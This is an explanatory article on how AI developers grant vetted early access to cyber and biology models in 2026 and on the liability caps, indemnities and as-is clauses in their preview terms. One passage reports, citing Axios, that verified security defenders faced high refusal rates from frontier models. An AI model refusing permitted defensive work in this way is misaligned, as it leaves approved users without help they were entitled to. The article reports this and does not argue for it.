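# Conditional early access to frontier AI models and the liability terms attached

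## What is early access to an AI model, and what does a liability term do?

Early access to an AI model is use of the model by selected people, or on special terms, before or instead of general availability. A model is generally available when any eligible customer can use it on the developer's standard terms. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, grant early access to paying customers, security teams, outside researchers and government agencies. Some of the conditions they attach govern what people may do with the model, and others, called liability terms, settle who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

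The application form for OpenAI's specialised cyber models both sets conditions on access and assigns liability. In the version that OpenAI used in August 2026, a security firm describes itself and its intended work and accepts a Participant Addendum, which becomes part of its main contract with OpenAI. The firm warrants that its answers are true, promises to do only defensive, authorised security work, and takes responsibility for everything that happens under its approved log-ins. OpenAI may suspend the firm without a refund whenever it judges that the safety of its services or its own business requires it. If the firm breaks the addendum and OpenAI owes money to a third party as a result, the firm must cover that amount and legal fees, and the main contract's limit on the firm's liability no longer applies. The firm accepts all these terms when it applies, before OpenAI has decided whether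 to admit it. OpenAI warns applicants to the programme, now called Daybreak, that approval is not automatic.

### Four kinds of early access

The most open kind of early access is a preview, a model or feature that a developer offers under beta, preview or pre-release terms, often to any customer who wants it. Customers can try it early, and the developer can find faults and gauge demand before vouching for the product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes such services in its *Service Specific Terms* for business customers as temporary and unsuitable for production use, meaning that they should not be used to run a live business.

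In a vetted access programme, the developer approves each user's identity and purpose before granting access. Developers do this because much security work looks like an attack. A defender who analyses malware or checks whether a flaw is exploitable asks a model for the same help as a criminal would. Blocking such requests for everyone would also block defenders, so the developer lifts some of the blocks for people it has checked. Vetted users may still get the same underlying model as other users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos, which only vetted organisations can use, shares its underlying model with the more widely available Claude Fable 5.2, and that the two differ in the safeguards that limit Fable in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology.

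Outside testers get access to look for dangers the developer's own staff have missed. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply to use forthcoming models, including o3-mini. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), researchers could use the models only for safety research and could not share their access, while OpenAI could read their prompts to enforce the terms and could end their access without notice. The researchers had no duty to report anything. OpenAI classed the arrangement as a "Beta Service". Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that OpenAI offers its beta services "as-is" and excludes them from the indemnities it gives elsewhere. An unpaid researcher looking for hazards may therefore have no more protection than a customer trying out a new feature.

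Governments test early-access models, use them and sometimes help vet applicants for access. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute as independent evaluators of that model. Agencies that use a model can get their own terms. OpenAI limits government participants to defensive work on an approved government mission, and it drops the duty to reimburse OpenAI where the law bars an agency from accepting one. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, every organisation that seeks the highest tier of access undergoes an in-depth review in collaboration with the US government.

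Types of early access differ in who can use the model and under which contract, and the names developers choose are a poor guide to the type. Anthropic called an earlier model Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a "gated research preview", although only approved organisations could use it.

### Why developers open a model whose risks they have not measured

An uncharacterised risk is a possible harm whose likelihood or size nobody has yet measured well enough to describe to users. Even a thoroughly tested model can carry such risks. Anthropic's staff tested Mythos Preview at length before letting outsiders use it, and *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page on its access programme for defenders of critical software, credits the model with finding thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. The model's capability was well documented,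 but laboratory tests are much worse at showing how often outsiders would misuse a model, what they would try, and how much damage would follow.

One reason to open the model anyway is that use produces this missing evidence. When OpenAI (2020) launched commercial access to its GPT-3 models, it said it was starting with a private beta because it could not "anticipate all of the possible consequences of this technology". It wanted to see what problems arose in real use while it still had few users. Selected outsiders can also run studies that a developer might not. Researchers at Cornell University who worked with OpenAI on an earlier model, GPT-2, found that 72% of one group of readers judged news articles written by the model credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said that this and similar findings made it more cautious about releasing language models.

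The second reason is to give defenders a head start. If organisations that maintain widely used software can search it with a powerful model first, they can repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Anthropic said in 2026 that it could not yet offer Mythos-class models to everyone because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the necessary safeguards. Withholding the models from everyone would have left the flaws in place. The argument is good for as long as the lead lasts, but the developer does not control how long that is. Within six months of announcing GPT-2, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it.

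Revenue is another motive. OpenAI listed it first among its reasons for selling access to GPT-3 through an interface instead of publishing the model. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text by which developers meter use). Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the participants and others, which suggests that money was not its only motive, although free credits are also a common way to win customers. A developer's published account of its motives is not the best evidence of how much each one mattered.

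The conditions follow from the same uncertainty. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch what users do and shut them out, and OpenAI gave this in 2020 as a reason not to publish GPT-3 itself: nobody can recall a published model. Vetting helps, but OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* admits that identity and purpose checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Some harm will get through, and a developer that cannot estimate it cannot set a price that covers it. A contract can put a number where the estimate is missing. If 1,000 customers each agree that they can recover at most $1,000, the developer's exposure to all of them together is at most $1 million, whatever the model turns out to do. (That holds only as far as courts enforce the limit, and only against those customers.)

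### From staged release to vetted users

Developers first limited access by model size. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), over "concerns about malicious applications", according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It published a much smaller version with 124 million parameters instead. In a staged release, it then published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and finally the full model, leaving time between releases to study the risks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) counts four sizes over nine months. Meanwhile OpenAI let four research organisations study the unreleased full model, and it published a non-commercial legal agreement that others could copy for sharing models, so a contract accompanied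 early access from the start. With GPT-3, in June 2020, OpenAI limited access by customer and by use. It admitted companies and researchers to a private beta, planning to broaden access over time, and reviewed each application before it could go live, asking how open-ended it was and who its end users would be. In 2026 access came to depend mainly on who the user was. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot in February, and on 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which, as Nolan (2026) reported, gave a group of technology and security firms a model that Anthropic feared could pose unprecedented cybersecurity risks. GPT-2's restrictions ended when the last version was released, but the newer restrictions can continue after a launch because the public and vetted users may have the same model at the same time with different safeguards.

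### What the liability terms do

Four legal instruments come up repeatedly in this field. The table gives each with an example in simplified wording.

| Term | What the parties agree | Example | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As-is clause | The service comes with no promise about its quality, safety or fitness | "The developer supplies this preview as is, and the customer accepts its faults." | Nowhere: the customer absorbs its own loss |
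| Liability cap | One party can recover only a limited sum from the other | "The developer's total liability will not exceed $1,000." | From developer to customer, up to the ceiling |
| Indemnity | One party will pay the other's losses, usually from claims by outsiders | "The customer will cover what the developer owes to others because the customer broke these terms." | From customer to developer, and on to the outsider |
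| Waiver | A person agrees in advance not to hold someone liable for a harm | "I will not sue the manufacturer if this robot injures me while I test it." | Nowhere: the injured person absorbs the loss |

Suppose a wholesaler has paid a developer $40,000 in fees over the past year. It lets a preview model rewrite its ordering software, and the faulty result costs it $500,000 in lost sales. The as-is clause applies first. The wholesaler cannot claim that the developer broke a promise to deliver working code, because the developer made no such promise. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) notes that a buyer on these terms accepts even faults that are not immediately apparent.

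If the wholesaler wins a claim on some other ground, the cap limits how much it can recover. Anthropic limits its liability for beta services to the lesser of $1,000 and the past twelve months' fees, so the wholesaler would recover $1,000. Treude quotes Anthropic's consumer terms as setting the limit at the greater of the amount paid and $100. Under a cap of that type, the wholesaler could recover up to $40,000.

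Now suppose the faulty software also exposes the records of a clinic that buys from the wholesaler, and the clinic sues the developer and wins $2 million. The cap doesn't limit that award, because the clinic never agreed to it. But if the wholesaler agreed to indemnify the developer and the indemnity covers the claim, the wholesaler owes the developer the $2 million. Indemnities differ in what triggers them. In OpenAI's addendum for cyber users, the trigger is a breach of the addendum. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic required businesses using its models through its programming interface to indemnify it against essentially any claim connected with that use, whether or not there had been a breach. A developer can also indemnify its customers. OpenAI promises enterprise customers some protection against claims over what its models produce, but a customer that has switched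 off the relevant safety features loses it.

Most AI contracts combine disclaimers with liability caps, and did so well before the restricted programmes of 2026. The Institute's comparison of five developers in October 2023 found that all five used as-is clauses and broadly excluded damages. Its table lists four as capping any remaining liability at $200 or less, or at the price paid. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the consumer terms of six chatbots as of November 2025. All six disclaimed any assurance of quality, to paying and non-paying users alike, and made users liable for the model's outputs as well as their own inputs. Treude found more variety in indemnities, with some providers of coding tools demanding sweeping ones. All three studies looked mainly at standard terms, so early access adds its special conditions to terms that already favour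 the developer.

A signed waiver of injury claims differs from an as-is clause, although people often call any fine print that protects a company a waiver. An as-is clause withdraws promises about the product. It does not by itself excuse carelessness, so a customer may still argue that the developer was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. A valid waiver ends that claim. The person who signs a waiver is also typically the one whose body is at risk, whereas a firm that accepts an AI developer's terms is mostly allocating business losses. Under OpenAI's addendum, the firm agrees to pay for certain claims by others but waives none of its own.

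In practice, a low cap can have nearly the same effect as a waiver. The wholesaler that loses $500,000 and recovers $1,000 has lost 99.8% of its claim. But the law may treat caps and waivers differently, and a ruling on a skier's waiver is only a rough guide to a software contract between companies. None of the four terms takes away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. The clinic can still sue the developer, and the indemnity only moves the final bill to the wholesaler, if the wholesaler can pay it.

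## Which early access programmes do developers run, and how do they choose users?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run vetted access programmes for cybersecurity, and Anthropic and OpenAI run others for biology. The programmes changed quickly during 2026. In April, Anthropic gave its strongest cyber model mainly to organisations it had picked. By December, a freelance security researcher with a passport and a paid subscription could apply for that model's successor, and Anthropic aimed to answer within two days.

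### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to its model, Claude Mythos Preview, to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Both groups could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and they shared $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic gave another $4 million in cash to open-source security, of which $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

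Anthropic's staff had already used the model to search for flaws. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The maintainers have fixed all of these. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that can later prove what it knew without revealing the flaw.

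Anthropic reported that by 2 June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It said in the same announcement that the slow part was now checking, reporting and repairing what the model found. Because the total counts flaws found rather than fixed, it is better evidence of the model's skill than of safer software.

Anthropic added about 150 organisations that day, from more than 15 countries. Many worked in sectors that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose them mainly by how much damage an attack on their code could do. It estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity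 program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access too.

Glasswing now had about 200 members, all selected by hand. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need tools this strong, so the programme had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

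Anthropic reached more people by giving them a model's results without direct access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can prompt a model directly and steer it towards harm. From 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could use Claude Security to scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they cannot use the scan to ask Mythos for a working attack. Anthropic also began helping security companies build Mythos 5 into their own products on the same principle, and set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software.

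On 6 October Anthropic also opened its Mythos models to applicants, through an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Glasswing's members move into the programme's highest tier and do not need new approval for the models they already use.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

Mythos is for vetted users, and Fable is the same model with more safeguards. The split dates from June 2026, when *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, described the launch of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The current versions are Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2.

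According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, automated filters flag risky questions sent to Fable, and in most Claude applications an older, less capable model answers them instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). Mythos users face fewer of these blocks. Fable and Mythos both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, so customers cannot get past the safeguards by paying more. Outside the restricted areas, the two perform almost equally. Anthropic reports that Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks.

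Verification changes an account's permissions, which Anthropic grants in three tiers. The second tier's name refers to a red team, a group that attacks its own or a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points. An exploit is code that turns a flaw into a working attack.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
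| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2. For Defense Access, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. They must also describe their security work and accept the terms. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number, and declare that they have certain security controls. These controls tighten on 15 December 2026, when Defense Access will require phishing-resistant sign-in and stop accepting long-lived API keys, the codes that programs use to reach a model.

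Red Team Access requires proof of a track record. A security testing firm can qualify with one public credential in its own name, such as recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without such a credential must instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two certified testers, and client work from the past 12 months. A company with its own red team can cite a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year, but it must also name the team's leader and document the team's skill. Organisations in this tier also need background checks and devices they control.

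Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems and must explain which tasks Red Team Access does not allow. Anthropic thinks most operators of power grids or hospitals don't need it because Defense Access covers ordinary protection. Meeting a tier's listed requirements does not guarantee approval. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier can use that one while the review continues, and anyone Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days.

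Some criteria are outside an applicant's control. Anthropic said in October that it considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the models for its clients needs further approval for each service. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's staff run the model and clients see only the finished report or repair. It also accepts some defensive products that do not give customers the model's raw output, but not yet products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

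### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI let in far more people from the start. In April, it planned to extend Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that passed verification checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported the plan and contrasted it with Anthropic's much narrower release of Mythos Preview.

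Approved users still had requests refused. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from frontier models generally. On 10 August OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

A filter outside the model may block a security request, or the model may refuse it because OpenAI trained it to. At launch, the Blue tier removed the outside filter from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but left the model's training unchanged. The Red tier added access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less often. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the usual filter and 2.0% with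 Blue access, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%.

Blue is thus almost useless for offensive testing. The test did not measure how much Blue helps with the everyday defensive work it is meant for. The Red model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another OpenAI test, which scored models on finding flaws and reporting them well. OpenAI thinks this was because Cyber's reports were shorter and less detailed.

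OpenAI has since released newer general models, and it treats some differently from others. The table follows OpenAI's current published rules.

| Access | General-purpose models | Specialised cyber models | Intended work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard safeguards on every model | None | Secure coding, code review, repairing flaws | No application needed |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; standard safeguards on Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | None | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking flaws and repairs | Individuals and organisations |
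| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on all the models in the row above | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval; GPT-5.5-Cyber only for organisations that already have it | Authorised test attacks, exploit development, advanced research into flaws | Businesses and other organisations |

An individual applies for Blue in five steps:

1. The applicant, who must be at least 18, takes out an eligible paid plan.
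2. They turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords with at least two stronger ways to sign in. One must be a physical hardware key, a small device that the user needs at hand to sign in. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account.
3. They verify their identity.
4. They register the hardware key a second time, specifically for Daybreak.
5. They check the result. Completing every step does not guarantee approval.

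Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions.

To apply for Daybreak, an organisation fills in a form about its security team, its planned defensive work and the OpenAI account it will use. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. An approved organisation must agree to OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which bans attacks on computer systems and unauthorised security testing. Access begins only when an administrator switches Daybreak on for chosen staff or projects, and the organisation must keep it out of anything its customers use. OpenAI warns that no purchase or contract guarantees access.

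To use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, an organisation needs Red approval, then separate approval for this model, and then a security setup that OpenAI has verified. It can use the model through OpenAI's API only from approved network addresses. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by researchers. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, OpenAI at first restricted it to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful if misused.

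For individuals, the contrast Axios drew between Anthropic and OpenAI in April has reversed. A lone researcher who passes Anthropic's checks can use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work with fewer blocks. OpenAI offers the same researcher reduced refusals only on older models, because Blue leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and the other recent models. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers.

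### Restricted models for biology

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, on 16 April 2026. The first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Researchers were warning at the time that people could misuse models trained on biological data to design dangerous pathogens. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI accepted only qualified enterprise customers in the United States at launch. They had to be doing legitimate research with a public benefit, have controls against misuse, and confine the model to approved users in secure environments.

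In September OpenAI took GPT-Rosalind out of research preview and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. OpenAI still vets applicants, so the end of the preview did not make the model generally available. Organisations with a Business or Enterprise agreement can request it, but OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that buying a subscription does not give access.

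Anthropic was slower to open its strongest models to biologists. In August 2026 it said its Fable models would keep blocking professional questions about biology and drug development, which left most researchers in biology and chemistry with the less capable Opus models. At the time, it was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. Life scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, but the announcement does not list selection criteria. Approval for cybersecurity work leaves the biology safeguards in place.

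The argument for giving defenders a head start is weaker in biology than in software. A software company that learns of a flaw can sometimes release a fix within days, whereas a vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute. The main justification for a programme like GPT-Rosalind is therefore the research it makes possible.

### Google's trusted testers

On 21 July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model that finds and repairs software flaws. Google limited it to governments and trusted partners, who would at first use it only through CodeMender, Google's own tool for the same task. Two days later, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published neither selection criteria nor a date for wider release.

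Google later set up the Fairwind Program for a trusted group of its cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* says that participants get a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, combined with CodeMender. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. A participant may give access only to its own security, incident response or testing teams, must keep track of which employees use it, and may not share or resell it. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs those that are not yet customers to its instructions for getting started.

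### Who should get access first?

In AI policy, giving cyber defenders an advantage through access to AI is called differential access. The framework sets out three approaches, which become stricter as a model's cyber abilities grow. Under "promote access", for low-risk abilities, a developer makes the model widely available and may pay or help defenders to adopt it. Under "manage access", it checks who users are and controls which abilities each of them gets. Under "deny by default", for the most dangerous abilities, it admits only a few users, or in the extreme case only its own staff and governments. Even the strictest approach is meant to help defenders, for instance by having the approved users test other organisations' systems.

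A developer chooses between the approaches by first assessing what the model can do and deciding what it wants to protect. It then judges each group of defenders by maturity (how securely they could use the model) and criticality (how much other people depend on them). A group can rank high on one measure and low on the other. For example, a small water utility may serve a whole town but have nobody on staff who could run an advanced model safely. Direct access might add a risk, so the utility may be better off with a finished repair from a supplier that has access.

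Glasswing began with something close to a deny-by-default approach, while the Cyber Verification Program looks more like managed access. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic can use more than one approach for it at once.

One argument for favouring defenders is that a single repair can protect many people. A repair to a web browser, for example, protects everyone who installs it. Refusing everyone access would also leave defenders without the model, while attackers may steal a strong model, build their own, or use an openly available one that is only slightly weaker. But a head start helps only if defenders use it to make repairs, and Anthropic reported a bottleneck at that step.

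One objection is that a private company's choice of users can entrench firms that are already large. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reports that when news of Mythos leaked in March, shares in seven security companies fell 5% to 11% because investors worried that AI would undercut the companies' products. In April two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became Glasswing launch partners. The other five were not on the public list, although some may have been among the 40 or more organisations that Anthropic didn't name.

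CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco also belong to OpenAI's programme for companies that build its cyber models into their own products and services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists them alongside Accenture, IBM, three of the Big Four accounting firms and smaller specialists such as SpecterOps. These partners do not pass on access to the models, so a company that cannot qualify for access itself must buy a partner's products or services to benefit from the models.

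How serious this is depends on what the favoured firm does with its access. If Google uses Mythos to repair its own browser, Google's size is a good reason to choose it, because the repair reaches many people. If a security company uses the model to improve a service it sells, part of the gain comes at the expense of rivals without access. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work, which at least distinguishes the two uses, but an approved seller still gets an advantage.

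The objection was stronger in April than it is now. Individuals and open-source maintainers can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, and small testing firms have their own route to Red Team Access. Smaller companies had also gained access before the October expansion. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had accepted ArmorCode, a security software company, although the programme then covered only Opus and Sonnet models.

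Access for offensive work is even harder for newcomers to get. A testing firm founded six months ago, with no accepted credential, does not meet Anthropic's published requirements for Red Team Access, however skilled its staff are. Self-employed testers cannot apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red at all. These rules may be sensible, since a long record is harder to fake than stated good intentions, but they also protect established firms from new competitors. Acceptance rates by applicant size would show how large this effect is, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives them on its programme pages.

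When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind. If that body also chose the users, it would probably still favour large organisations, because they tend to be more mature and more critical, but it would not be choosing among its own customers.

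## Which liability terms apply to previews open to any customer?

Customers can use most previews without anyone's approval. Once a customer turns on a preview feature or selects a preview model, the developer's preview clause governs that use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all put this clause in supplementary terms that override the main contract where the two conflict, so a company that reads only the main contract can miss it.

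### The three clauses compared

The table covers business customers. The OpenAI column combines the company's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, with the May 2025 version of its main contract for businesses. The Google column combines the company's rules for all cloud products that are not yet generally available with its extra rules for generative AI.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
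|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a preview | Alpha, preview, early access or beta services | Services in pre-release, beta, preview or similar trial form | Cloud products before general availability |
| Warranty | None | None | None |
| Indemnity from the developer | None | None | None |
| Limit on the developer's liability | No liability at all in the main contract; no figure in the *Service terms* | The lesser of $1,000 and the past 12 months' fees | The lesser of $25,000 and the main contract's limit |
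| Permitted use | Offered for testing and evaluation, with no separate ban on production use | A warning that the service may not suit production use, but no ban | Evaluation and testing only, with exemptions |
| Disclosure of outputs | No special limit | No special limit | Not to third parties, with the same exemptions |

OpenAI's business customers lose a warranty by choosing a preview, but Anthropic's customers don't, because Anthropic also sells its finished services as-is. The warranty row doesn't show this difference. In its main contract, OpenAI warrants that its finished services will work, in all material respects, as their documentation describes. It also lets a customer leave the contract if an update materially reduces what a service can do. Neither protection covers beta features.

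OpenAI's terms limit its liability the most. For finished services, OpenAI caps its liability at the past 12 months' payments, except for its own gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct. For beta services, it accepts no liability "despite anything to the contrary in the Agreement". Read literally, those words remove the exception for gross negligence.

Google's limit is higher, at $25,000, and has more exceptions. It appears in Google Cloud's *Cloud Identity Service Specific Terms*, which cover a service for managing staff log-ins, and in the terms for its main cloud platform. The platform's terms keep the main contract's exceptions for death or injury caused by negligence, for fraud, and for infringement of the other party's intellectual property. Google amended its preview rules in December 2025 and again in May 2026, but Google Cloud's change log, which runs to July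 2026, lists no change to the limit. Courts might not uphold every clause in these contracts as written.

### Anthropic's limit of $1,000

In its current Beta Services clause, Anthropic warns that beta services are temporary and may not be suitable for production use. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the customer's use of the service or reliance on it, provides no indemnity, and limits its liability to $1,000 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

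Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* ordinarily cap liability at the customer's fees for the past 12 months. For betas, the cap is those fees or $1,000, whichever is less. The beta cap is therefore lower than the ordinary cap only for customers that paid more than $1,000 in that period.

Suppose a customer pays Anthropic $240,000 a year and loses $2 million because of a model's error. The customer can recover at most $240,000 (12% of its loss) if the model was a finished service, or $1,000 (0.05%) if it was a beta service. Moving a task from a finished model to a preview therefore cuts Anthropic's maximum liability to that customer by $239,000.

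The customer may get less than the cap even on a finished service. It must first show that Anthropic is liable, which is hard when Anthropic has promised so little about quality. The *Commercial Terms* also exclude indirect losses, listing lost profits, revenue and data as examples. If $1.9 million of the loss was revenue and $100,000 was the direct cost of repairing damaged systems, an arbitrator who applied the exclusion to all of the revenue would count only the $100,000, and the $240,000 cap would make no difference. The beta clause does not lift this exclusion, so a preview customer faces both the exclusion and the lower cap.

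The liability cap is zero for a customer that has paid no fees, because the lesser of $1,000 and $0 is $0. This could happen to a start-up using only free credits, or to a new customer that has not yet paid its first bill. The ordinary cap would also be zero, since it equals the fees paid. A company that pays for one Anthropic service while trying another for free probably has a cap above zero, because the clause counts fees for "the Services" in general.

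The cap is zero because the clause uses "lesser" instead of "greater". Anthropic's consumer terms, which Treude quotes, use "greater", so an individual who has paid nothing could still recover up to $100. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a Google Cloud clause that limits liability for free services to $5,000. If that clause and the preview clause both apply, the lower limit governs and a non-paying customer could recover up to $5,000.

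| Developer | Finished service, $240,000 in fees | Preview, $240,000 in fees | Preview, no fees paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $240,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| OpenAI | $240,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Google | The main contract's limit | $25,000, or the main contract's limit if lower | $5,000 |

The beta cap limits only Anthropic's liability, unlike the ordinary cap, which limits both sides'. If the same customer breaks the contract while using a preview, it can still owe Anthropic up to $240,000 for any resulting loss. It can owe more if one of its indemnities applies, because those have no cap.

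Anthropic has changed the clause's warning since 2025 but not its liability cap. In the version that took effect on 1 May 2025, Anthropic wrote that beta services "are not suitable for production use". Anthropic changed this to "may not be suitable" in a later version, and that wording remains in the current clause. The change makes it easier for a customer to argue that running a live business on a preview was reasonable. But the cap is the same in all three versions, so a customer who wins that argument can recover at most $1,000.

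It is harder to tell which cap applies when a customer uses a preview feature inside a finished product. Anthropic's lower cap covers all liability "related to" beta services. If a finished model deleted a company's records while using a beta tool for editing files, Anthropic could argue that the loss relates to the tool, and the customer could reply that the model made the mistake. For the customer in the example, the cap would be $1,000 if Anthropic's argument succeeded and $240,000 if it failed. Google addressed a similar problem in May 2026, when it clarified that preview components in a finished service do not cancel its unrelated commitments for that service. The word "unrelated" leaves room for dispute, but the clarification does establish that one preview component does not make the whole product a preview.

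### What a customer loses without the developer's indemnity

For some customers, the missing indemnity matters more than the low cap. An educational publisher, for example, uses a finished Claude model to write exercises for a textbook. A rival sues, alleging that the exercises copy its book. The rival wins $900,000, and the defence costs another $300,000.

Under the *Commercial Terms*, Anthropic must defend customers against claims that their paid, authorised use of its services, or the resulting outputs, violates someone else's intellectual property rights. This includes claims about the data Anthropic used to train the model. The publisher has to report the claim promptly and cooperate. Anthropic chooses the lawyers, runs the case and pays the judgment. The liability cap does not apply to this obligation, so Anthropic pays the whole $1.2 million even if the publisher has paid it only $5,000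 in fees.

If the publisher had used a beta model, it would have had to hire its own lawyers and pay the $1.2 million itself. It could then have tried to recover the money from Anthropic on some other ground, but Anthropic disclaims any warranty that its services do not infringe. Even if a claim had overcome that disclaimer, the cap would have limited the publisher's recovery to $1,000.

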